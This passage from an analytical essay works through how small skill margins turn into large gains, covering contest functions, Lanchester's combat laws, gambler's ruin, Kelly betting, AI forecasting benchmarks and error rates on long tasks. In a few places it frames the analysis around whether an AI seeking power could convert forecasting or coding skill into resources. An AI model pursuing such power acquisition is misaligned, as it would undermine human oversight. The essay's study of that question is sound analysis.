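The lower the exponent, the more resources a weaker competitor needs to make up for a gap in skill. In the board-game research described earlier, the resource was computing power, and the exponent was about 0.6 in chess and 1.3 in Hex. To even a match with 10 to 1 odds against it, a chess program would need about 46 times its opponent's computing power, and a Hex program about 6 times.

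Theory suggests a value of the exponent *r* for some other contests. Jia and colleagues describe a model of research in which firms run independent trials and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If every trial is equally promising, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the trials, so *r* is 1. Measuring the exponent is much harder. Researchers can rarely observe effort, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers, which leave out morale and intelligence. The score also affects how hard people try. Basketball coaches rest their best players once a game is safe, so Jia's study of the American professional league excluded every game in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters.

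A side's gain also depends on how much it spends to win. Tullock (2008) argued that contestants do not necessarily spend the full value of the prize between them, although many economists had assumed they do. With *r* = 1 and two equally skilled sides, each does best by spending a quarter of the prize, so together they spend half of it. If one side has ten times the other's strength, each does best by spending only 8.3% of the prize, because extra money has less effect on a lopsided contest. On average the stronger side then keeps 83% of the prize after costs and the weaker side 0.8%, so a tenfold lead in strength produces a hundredfold lead in net gains.

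In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

The constant *k* sets how much each extra unit affects the chance of winning. In the ratio form, spending $20 against $10 gives the same chance of winning as spending $2 billion against $1 billion, while the difference form makes the billion-dollar contest far more lopsided.

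The two forms also give different results for a side that spends nothing. In the ratio form, that side loses to any opponent who spends something, however skilled it is, because any strength multiplied by zero is zero. In the difference form, it still has some chance of winning. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends 66, and the second spends nothing but still gets 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits an open battlefield where everyone has full information, and the difference form suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and winners who get tired or distracted.

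*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from basic assumptions, and Jia and colleagues explain which assumption separates them. The ratio form applies if doubling both sides' resources would leave their chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form applies if giving both sides the same extra amount would. For skill, choosing between the forms is only a choice of units, since Bradley–Terry strength fits the ratio form and Elo fits the difference form. Money already has a unit, so choosing a form for it is an empirical claim about how spending affects the chances of winning.

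### Lanchester's laws of combat

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Under his linear law, which applies when soldiers fight one-on-one duels or fire into an area without seeing their targets, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers. If every soldier can aim at any enemy, strength is quality multiplied by the square of numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

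Suppose *A* soldiers of quality α fight *B* soldiers of quality β, where quality is the number of enemies that one soldier puts out of action per hour. The losses are

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which gives

αA² − βB² = constant

Under this square law, the side that starts with the larger value of quality times numbers squared will win if both fight to the end, because the difference between the two values never changes sign. If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 of equal quality to the end, the larger side wins with 866 left, the square root of 1,000² − 500². A force outnumbered three to one needs three times the enemy's quality to match it under the linear law and nine times under the square law.

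In calculating what a side needs to match its opponent, Lanchester's linear law works like a contest function with *r* = 1 and his square law like one with *r* = 2. But his equations include no luck. Hirshleifer observes that the stronger side always wins, which makes the equations the limiting case of a ratio contest with an infinite exponent.

The square law greatly reduces the value of good weapons. A machine gun that does the work of 16 rifles replaces only four riflemen, because the enemy can aim at one gunner all the fire it would have spread over four men. Suppose 100 such gunners fight 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where nobody can pick a target, the gunners are stronger by 1,600 to 1,200. At close range, where the square law applies, the riflemen are stronger by 1,440,000 to 160,000, and they would still be stronger if they lost half their number getting there. A skilled commander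 can therefore help by changing which law applies, as well as by making each soldier better.

Skill can also keep an enemy from combining its forces. Under the square law, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other, since 5² = 4² + 3². If those two armies fought together, they would be almost twice as strong as the army of 50,000.

### How well the laws fit real battles

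The best-known success of Lanchester's square law is a 1954 analysis of the 1945 American landing on Iwo Jima, which Stymfal (2022) repeated in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*. The law explained 99.4% of the variation in American troop numbers over the 36 days. In the fitted equations, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American. But 21,500 defenders faced 54,000 Americans, joined by another 19,000 in the first week. Under the square law, a force outnumbered 3.4 to 1 needs each of its soldiers to be more than 11 times as effective as each opponent to be evenly matched.

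The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the equations had to match only one smooth curve. Even the linear law explained 90% of the variation, and Stymfal found a wide range of other equations that explained more than 99%.

Lanchester's laws fit other battles with daily records badly. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. For Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, the laws explained only about a tenth of the variation, according to *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010). An earlier analysis had explained about 80% by splitting the battle into four phases, but simply assuming average losses within each phase worked equally well. For the Ardennes, one researcher found support for the linear law in ten days of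 data, but *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used the whole campaign and found that neither law fitted.

Pincombe and colleagues found one reason Lanchester's model failed at Kursk. Lanchester assumed that more soldiers fire more shots, but from the fourth day onward, German small-arms ammunition use was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. The Battle of Britain is also a problem for the square law. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, found that German aircraft losses rose with the number of German sorties, although under the square law they should depend on the number of British sorties.

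The ratio of forces also predicts the winner poorly. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, found this both in 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44 and in an older collection of battles from 1618 to 1905. She also estimated how a force's own size affects its losses, using an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. The estimate was −0.59, which would mean that troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties. It rose to a more sensible 0.47 when she replaced troop numbers with a measure of combat power that included terrain, weapons, morale and leadership. Fain concluded that tactics are important in determining results.

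Battles also tend to end when one side gives up, long before either is wiped out. *Combat Models and Historical Data* (Weiss, 1966), a study of the American Civil War, modelled the chance of winning as depending only on each force's ability to keep fighting after losing a given fraction of its troops.

Numbers still matter. Commanders who choose to attack a larger force usually have some other advantage, so historical records probably understate the effect of numbers when all else is equal. But the figures of three and nine only illustrate how concentrated fire works, and are unsuitable for calculating how much skill a small force needs.

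### Many small contests

A small margin can become decisive through repetition. Suppose two players have *N* units of money between them and bet one unit at a time until one of them is broke. One player starts with *i* units, wins each bet with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Let P(i) be this player's chance of ending up with everything. The next bet leaves the player with one unit more or one unit less, so

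P(i) = p·P(i+1) + q·P(i−1)

Since *p* and *q* add up to 1, the left side equals p·P(i) + q·P(i). Rearranging gives

P(i+1) − P(i) = (q/p) × (P(i) − P(i−1))

Each extra unit therefore raises the chance of success by q/p times as much as the unit before it. These gains form a geometric series that starts from P(0) = 0 and reaches P(N) = 1. Adding them up gives the "gambler's ruin" formula, which Sigman (2009) proves in the same way:

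P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

If the bets are fair, the formula becomes i/N, so a player with a tenth of the money has a 10% chance of taking all of it. The table shows how much a small edge raises that chance. Winning 51% of bets corresponds to a lead of 7 Elo points, and winning 55% to a lead of 35.

| Starting money | Fair bets | Wins 51% of bets | Wins 55% of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of 10 | 10% | 12% | 21% |
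| 10 units of 100 | 10% | 34% | 87% |
| 100 units of 1,000 | 10% | 98% | over 99.99% |

The player has the same share of the money in every row, but more units allow more bets, and luck matters less over many bets. If both players start with the same number of units, the formula reduces to Elo's formula with the rating gap multiplied by that number. With ten units each, a 35-point lead is equivalent to a 349-point lead, and the better player wins all the money 88% of the time.

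The opponent's wealth has little effect on the better player's chance of winning everything. A player who starts with 10 units and wins 55% of one-unit bets has an 87% chance of doing so even against an opponent with a million units. The risk of going broke is greatest near the start, and a player who survives it builds up a reserve that bad luck is very unlikely to exhaust. A richer opponent mainly makes the contest longer. If the same player starts with 10 of 100 total units, the contest lasts 766 bets on average. If a player starts with 100 of 1,000 units and wins 51% of bets, it lasts about 44,000 bets, or 120 years at one bet a day.

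The bets have to be small. A player who starts with 10 of the 100 units in play and always stakes everything, or just enough to reach 100 if that is less, ends up with all the money only 14% of the time, even with a 55% chance of winning each bet. The bets also have to be independent, because a trader who makes a hundred bets that all depend on the same mistaken belief has in effect made one large bet.

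The opponent must also keep playing and never improve. Few people would lose hundreds of bets without changing their approach or walking away, and some of Leela's human opponents learned to beat it. Opponents with outside income can also replace what they lose, so the better player may never bankrupt them.

The formula also assumes that money doesn't help anyone win a bet, and even a small effect of money can remove the advantage of skill. Suppose each bet is a ratio contest in which both players use all the money they have. If the exponent on money is only 0.1, a more skilled player with 10 units against 90 wins the first bet 49.5% of the time instead of 55%. If the exponent is 1, that player wins 12% of the time. The same effect makes a player who gets ahead harder to stop. A small margin in skill therefore builds a fortune most easily where the poorer side can compete on equal terms, such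 as in a market where a small investor gets the same prices as a bank.

### Prizes for the best

In some markets a tiny lead brings a large reward without any repetition. The economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). First, quantity is a poor substitute for quality, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. Second, one performer can serve a huge audience at little extra cost, for example through a recording. When both conditions hold, income rises much faster than talent.

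The top performer's income can be very different from the value its margin in skill adds. Suppose two developers sell similar programs for $10, copies cost nothing to make, and a million customers each want one of the two. One program is worth $100 to each customer and the other $99. If everyone notices the difference, the better developer earns $10 million and the other earns nothing. But if the better program disappeared, customers would buy the other one and lose $1 each, so the margin adds only $1 million. Price competition can close this gap. If the losing developer cuts its price to almost nothing, the winner can charge only about $1, and its income falls to about $1 million.

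Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied the economics of superstars to chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, a better executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more at a larger company, and the largest company outbids the others for the best executive. They estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best one would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, even though the best earns more than six times as much as the 250th.

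Company size accounts for the difference. An improvement of 0.016% is worth $4 million to a company valued at $25 billion and $80 million to one valued at $500 billion. The model also fits US data from 1980 to 2003, when executive pay and the market value of large companies both rose sixfold. But Gabaix and Landier inferred the gap in talent from pay and company size, assuming that companies compete for talent and pay what it is worth. If executives owe part of their pay to friendly boards, the 0.016% is not a reliable measure of talent.

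Someone who becomes head of a $500 billion company by being very slightly better than the next candidate can direct its staff, equipment and spending, within limits set by the board and the law. Neither their salary nor the improvement in the company's results measures these resources, and winning the position may matter far more for their power than either.

### Where returns are steep and where they are flat

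A player who wins 55% of games earns an average of $55 from a single game for $100, only $5 more than an evenly matched player would. If the $100 goes instead to whoever wins more of 101 games, the same player gets it about 84% of the time. A small margin in skill therefore brings in much more when many independent results count towards one prize than when a single noisy result decides it.

Returns to skill are steeper still if winners can use their gains to improve their later chances, as a company does when it spends profits on better equipment. Returns also depend on the cost of serving more people. A surgeon with slightly better results can still treat only a limited number of patients, while the maker of slightly better software can supply the whole market. Returns flatten if rivals can quickly copy the better method or if customers can't tell the difference. There may be no margin left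 to gain in an activity with a low performance ceiling, such as noughts and crosses.

Where the exponent on resources is high, a rich side can turn a small lead in skill into near-certain victory, but a skilled newcomer with little money will usually lose. The newcomer does better to start where resources matter less and build up enough of them before moving to contests where they matter more.

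## From forecasting accuracy to money

In prediction markets, a skilled newcomer with little money can compete on nearly equal terms. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 50 cents therefore amounts to a forecast that the event has a 50% chance of happening, and anyone with a better forecast can bet against it.

### Two ways to score a forecast

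Percent correct is a poor measure of probability forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. Forecasts of 60% and 100% both count as "yes", so both are right 60% of the time, although the second is badly overconfident.

The Brier score separates them. If *p* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

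Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. In the example, the forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24 and the one who says 100% can expect 0.40. Always saying 50% gives 0.25. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from luck, and nobody can remove it. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the probability, so a forecaster who knows *q* beats a market price of *m* by (m − q)² on average.

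The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 60% forecast scores ln 0.6, or −0.51, if the event happens and ln 0.4, or −0.92, if it doesn't. Zero is the best possible score, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. The same mistake gets a Brier score of 1, which is the worst possible on that scale.

### How the log score becomes growth

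In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how fast a bettor's money can grow. Suppose that Yes contracts cost *m*, No contracts cost 1 − *m*, and there are no fees. A bettor who thinks the chance is *p* spends the share *p* of their money on Yes and the share 1 − *p* on No. Each dollar spent on Yes buys 1/m contracts, so a Yes result multiplies the bettor's wealth by p/m. A No result multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). In logarithms, the change in wealth is

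ln p − ln m if the event happens

ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − m) if it doesn't

Either way, it equals the bettor's log score minus the log score of the market price. Over a series of bets these logarithms add up, so a bettor who reinvests everything grows richer by exactly their total advantage in log score. With a true chance of *q*, the average growth per bet is

G = q ln(p/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

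The slope of G with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. The money grows fastest when it is divided in proportion to the true chances.

One Yes contract and one No contract together are always worth $1, so holding both is the same as holding cash. Suppose a bettor has $100 and knows that the chance of Yes is 60% when each contract costs 50 cents. Spending $60 on Yes and $40 on No buys 120 Yes contracts and 80 No contracts. The 80 pairs are equivalent to $80 in cash, so the bettor is effectively betting $20 on Yes and ends up with $120 if the outcome is Yes or $80 if it is No.

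| True chance | Market price | Brier advantage | Share of wealth at risk | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 20% | 2.0% | 34 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.39% | 177 |

The Brier advantage is 100 times larger in the top row, but the money grows only about five times as fast. For small margins, growth is roughly

G ≈ (q − m)² / (2m(1 − m))

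The numerator of this fraction is the Brier advantage. The denominator is 0.5 at a price of 50 cents but only about 0.02 at a price of one cent. An error of one percentage point hardly matters near even odds, but a one-cent contract with a 2% chance of paying out is priced at half its value. Ranking forecasters by Brier score can therefore miss one who is good at judging rare events, and insurers make or lose much of their money on such events.

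Growth depends on the size of the bet as well as the quality of the forecast. If the bettor in the top row staked 40% of their wealth each time instead of 20%, their wealth would shrink by about 0.2% per bet, even though every bet has a positive expected profit. Staking 10% would keep three-quarters of the growth with half the swings. Smaller stakes are sensible because nobody knows the true chance. If the market's 50% was right all along, a bettor who believes in 60% and stakes 20% loses 2% per bet.

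### Only the margin over the price pays

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Such forecasts would also earn almost nothing, since nobody would charge much less than $1 for a contract that pays $1 if the sun rises. Under Kelly's formula, a forecaster who always agrees with the market has a bankroll growth rate of zero, however good their scores are.

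A more accurate forecaster can lose money while a less accurate one makes it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and the event's true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 49% is off by 11 points and buys No, while one who says 95% is off by 35 points and buys Yes. If each stakes a dollar, the first loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents. The order reverses if both use Kelly's rule, which sets larger stakes for more confident forecasts. The first then stakes 2% of their wealth and loses 0.4% per bet in the long run, while the second stakes 90% and loses 41%.

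Yang and colleagues measured both accuracy and profit in Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on the US prediction exchange Kalshi. AI models received the same news articles and market prices and forecast 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. For each contract, the researchers calculated what a $1 bet on whichever side the model thought was better value would have returned, with $1 being break-even.

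| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it still lost almost six cents on the dollar. Matching the market's accuracy would not have been enough to break even, since betting on the market's own probabilities lost ten cents. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate than Grok 4 but lost less money, although the uncertainty in its return is large enough to explain the difference.

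The betting rule was crude because it staked a dollar on every contract, including those where the model and the market nearly agreed, which a trader could skip. Several models beat the market when the event was still far off, but market prices absorbed late news faster and were more accurate near the end. An AI trader might therefore do better to concentrate on distant events, though this would tie up its money for longer.

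A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still make money if it has information that the price doesn't yet contain. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but combining its forecast with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. This can happen when the two make different mistakes. If the market is typically off by 10 percentage points and the AI by 15, and their errors are unrelated, then giving the AI a weight of 31% reduces the typical error to about 8 points. The bettor should stake according to the combined forecast, whose advantage over the market price in log score sets the growth rate of the bettor's money.

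### How AI forecasters are doing

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters over the past year. In September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places a few weeks before the contest ended. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

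Metaculus also runs a direct match between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus computes these points from the log score, and on yes-or-no questions 100 points equal one unit of natural logarithm, so Kelly's result can be used to convert them into money. If the bots' forecasts had been market prices, professionals betting against them by Kelly's rule would have gained about 22% per question in 2025 and about 0.25% in 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

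ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

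Matching superforecasters' accuracy doesn't guarantee a profit. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters can see a recent price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and none was significantly more accurate than the price after correcting for the number of tests. The top AI system, Cassi, and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier score advantages over the price of 0.022 and 0.017.

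That test is a little harsh, because the price in the forecasters' instructions was ten days older. But copying the older price would still have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the public ranking. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price scored 70.9. Most of those models' apparent forecasting skill came from the market price, and their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse.

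Some tests of forecasting accuracy don't compare forecasts with market prices. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that the startup Samaya predicted company earnings more accurately than analysts in 40 of 50 cases. That accuracy is impressive, but companies report higher earnings than analysts predict in most quarters, and investors know this. A trader with Samaya's forecasts makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect the surprise.

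Actual trading results are harder to interpret. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1 in late 2025, six AI models each traded cryptocurrencies for about two weeks with $10,000 of real money. Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, while GPT-5, the most accurate model in the table above, lost more than 60%. Two weeks of trading with borrowed money is weak evidence of skill, but the results show how much a trader can lose with poorly chosen stakes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander relays founders' claims of large profits, including $35 turned into $2 million on Kalshi. At the 2% growth in the earlier example, that would take about 540 bets. This is possible, but people who lose their $35 rarely tell anyone, so a few such stories would circulate even if most AI traders lost money.

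### Why the money stops growing

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that an agent can expect a Brier advantage of 0.01 to 0.03 over an accurate market, which it calls "intrinsically small". Though small as a score, this advantage would produce very large returns if it compounded. By Kelly's calculation, an advantage of 0.01 at even odds yields 2% growth per bet. Starting with $1,000 and making five such bets a week, one after another, a bettor would have about $190,000 after a year and $6.6 billion after three. Nobody achieves this, because the conditions the calculation depends on fail as the bets get larger.

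Fees reduce the margin on bets of any size. A two-cent fee on the 50-cent contract cuts growth from 2.0% to 1.3% per bet. Fees hurt the rare-event bettor much more, since a half-cent fee on the one-cent contract removes four-fifths of the growth and a one-cent fee removes all of it.

An accurate forecaster may find few people to bet against. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is priced at 50 cents, the event's true chance is 60%, and other traders offer $5,000 worth of contracts at prices spread evenly between 50 and 60 cents. A forecaster who buys them all pays 55 cents on average and gets about 9,100 contracts. The expected profit is about $450, and having more money to bet wouldn't increase it.

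Larger markets have the same problem at larger sums, because buying pushes the price up. A trader might know that a share is worth 2% more than its price, in a market where each $1 million of purchases raises the average price paid by 0.1%. The trader earns the most, $100,000, by buying $10 million's worth, and earns nothing by buying $20 million's worth. A trader who finds a 4% gap should buy $20 million's worth and will earn $400,000. Where price impact is the main limit, profit therefore rises more than proportionally with skill, since doubling the gap quadruples the profit. Capital beyond the amount needed for the best purchase adds nothing.

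Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the best-known case. Its returns averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). At that rate, $10 billion would become $1.6 trillion in ten years. But Renaissance kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because its methods didn't work as well with more money. The owners became very rich but still control only a tiny part of the world's capital.

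Ordinary funds show a weaker version of the pattern. Chen, Hong, Huang and Kubik (2004), in *Does Fund Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, found that larger US funds earned lower returns, mainly among funds that buy the shares of small, thinly traded companies. Even a very large difference in size lowered returns by somewhat less than one percentage point a year. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, corrected for biases in such estimates and could not confirm that a fund's own size mattered. They did find that returns fall as the whole industry grows, which makes sense if funds compete for the same mispriced shares.

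One way around price impact is to spread the money over more markets. The investment researcher Richard Grinold gave the rule for this in 1989:

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is a fund's average extra return divided by the typical size of its fluctuations. Skill here is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For a given level of skill, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of bets, *N*, because the average profit grows in proportion to *N* while the random fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with √*N*.

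A forecaster who calls 52.5% of even bets correctly has a skill of 0.05. With 100 bets a year, the information ratio is 0.5, and the forecaster loses money in about three years out of ten. With 1,600 bets a year, the ratio is 2, and the forecaster loses money in about one year out of 44. A person with four times the skill, who calls 60% correctly, needs only 100 bets a year to do equally well. AI systems can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, so Grinold's law suggests they could make good money even if they were less accurate than the best people on each question.

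Even small correlations between the bets greatly reduce the information ratio, though. If the results of each pair of bets have a correlation of just 0.01, then 1,600 bets are worth only 94 independent ones, and the information ratio falls from 2 to about 0.5. This is a particular danger for AI, because a thousand copies of one model make the same mistakes.

The last limit on profit is competition. When rivals can make the same forecast, they bet on it too, and the price moves until no profit is left. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A company with the best forecaster may therefore have about half a year before anyone with a subscription can forecast as well. It can earn a great deal in that time if it already has capital and access to large markets,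 but much less if it starts with $1,000.

### Forecasts that guide decisions

Forecasts are also valuable to people who never bet, and price impact and copying don't reduce that value in the same way. A frost warning that helps a farmer save a crop is just as useful to that farmer when the neighbours have it too.

Meteorologists measure this value with the cost–loss model. A user can pay a cost C to prevent a loss L that a bad event would cause. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is worthwhile when

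p > C/L

In a hypothetical fruit-growing region, frost comes on half of all nights, and each grower loses $100 on a frosty night unless they run heaters. Growers can use either of two reliable forecasting services, meaning that frost follows a 40% forecast 40% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Northern forecasts a 90% chance of frost on a fifth of nights and 40% on the rest, while Southern forecasts 10% on a fifth of nights and 60% on the rest. Both services have a Brier score of 0.21, and their log scores are also equal.

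| Cost of heating for a night | Value of Northern's forecasts | Value of Southern's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | nothing | $4 a night |
| $70 | $4 a night | nothing |
| $95 | nothing | nothing |

A forecast, however accurate, is worth money only if it changes a decision. A grower who pays $30 for heating should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 30%, which without a forecast means every night. Northern's forecasts never go below 40%, so the grower still heats every night and gains nothing. On the one night in five when Southern forecasts 10%, the grower leaves the heaters off, saving $30 and accepting an expected loss of $10, for a net gain of $20. The grower who pays $70 does the reverse, leaving the heaters off unless the forecast is 90%. The grower who pays $95 never heats under either service, so neither is worth anything to that grower.

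Like a chief executive's talent, a forecast is worth more when more is at stake. To profit from this, a forecaster must either have resources or sell forecasts to people who do.

Many decisions require conditional forecasts, which differ from the forecasts in contests. A finance minister considering a tax cut needs to know how likely a recession is with the cut and without it. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate. Such forecasts are hard to score because we see only the outcome of the option chosen. An AI trying to gain power would constantly need them to predict the effects of its possible actions.

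### How far ahead anyone can see

In chaotic systems, of which the weather is the standard example, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every *d* days, a measurement error of *e* grows to a size *E* that makes the forecast useless after

range = d × log₂(E/e)

Suppose that thermometers are accurate to a tenth of a degree, forecast errors double every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, or 10 days. Thermometers ten times as precise would extend the range to about 17 days, and thermometers a thousand times as precise would extend it only to 30. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the existing measurements but couldn't replace the missing ones.

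Greater accuracy probably extends weather forecasts by less than this formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to them. Each further refinement therefore adds less time than the one before, and day-to-day weather can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead.

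Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, discusses whether limits on prediction would also restrict a superhuman AI. He accepts that these limits are real and would apply to predicting human societies. But a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are anywhere near it. Sotala also reports a classification of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and accountants perform well while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. The poor records of experts who rarely get such feedback could mean that they are far below what is possible, which would leave an AI plenty of room to improve on them, or that the events they deal with are close to unpredictable.

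A good forecaster can choose which questions to answer. A bettor can ignore next month's weather and bet on contracts where they expect a profit. Planners can replace one long forecast with many short ones. Engineers get a spacecraft to Mars by measuring its path and correcting it along the way, so they don't need to predict every disturbance in advance.

Someone with enough resources can also make the situation more predictable. A company can fix its fuel price for a year by contract, and a fruit grower with a heated greenhouse no longer needs to predict frost. This weakens the argument that chaos would keep a superhuman planner from getting much done. But the grower has to pay for the greenhouse first, and a government that wants predictable elections has to control the voters or the officials who count the votes. A skilled forecaster can tell which of these arrangements would be worth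 having, but still needs to get the money or authority to set them up from somewhere else.

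## From coding accuracy to long tasks and research output

A programmer can sell finished work directly, while a forecaster needs someone to bet against or advise. Programmers also build AI systems, so an AI that programs well could speed up the development of its successors. Coding tests usually measure the share of short problems a system solves, but employers pay for longer work, in which one uncorrected mistake can spoil many good steps.

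### From errors per step to length of task

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a required chance of success *q* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can finish with that reliability:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e)

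| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When *e* is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the task length that a system has an even chance of completing is about 0.69/e. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and uses it to explain how progress can look slow on tests of single steps but fast on long tasks. When a system's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the gain shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, but the length of task it can finish doubles each time.

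The table also shows that tasks must be much shorter when users need more reliability. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step finishes a 693-step task half the time, but a customer who needs a 99% chance of success can trust it with tasks of only ten steps.

### When errors are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested how well real language models fit this picture, using a task easy enough to rule out poor planning or missing knowledge as causes of failure. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with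 a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would have done as well.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues traced part of the fall to earlier mistakes. They replaced a model's previous answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. Very large models were almost perfect after a long, correct history, but they too did worse after one full of mistakes. The researchers suggest this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a list with mistakes is likely to continue with more.

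Models trained to reason before they answer didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. None of the larger models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. By the formula, those lengths correspond to 99.990% and 99.948% accuracy per step. That difference of 0.04 percentage points would be too small to notice on most benchmarks, but it lets GPT-5 complete a task five times as long as Claude Sonnet 4 can.

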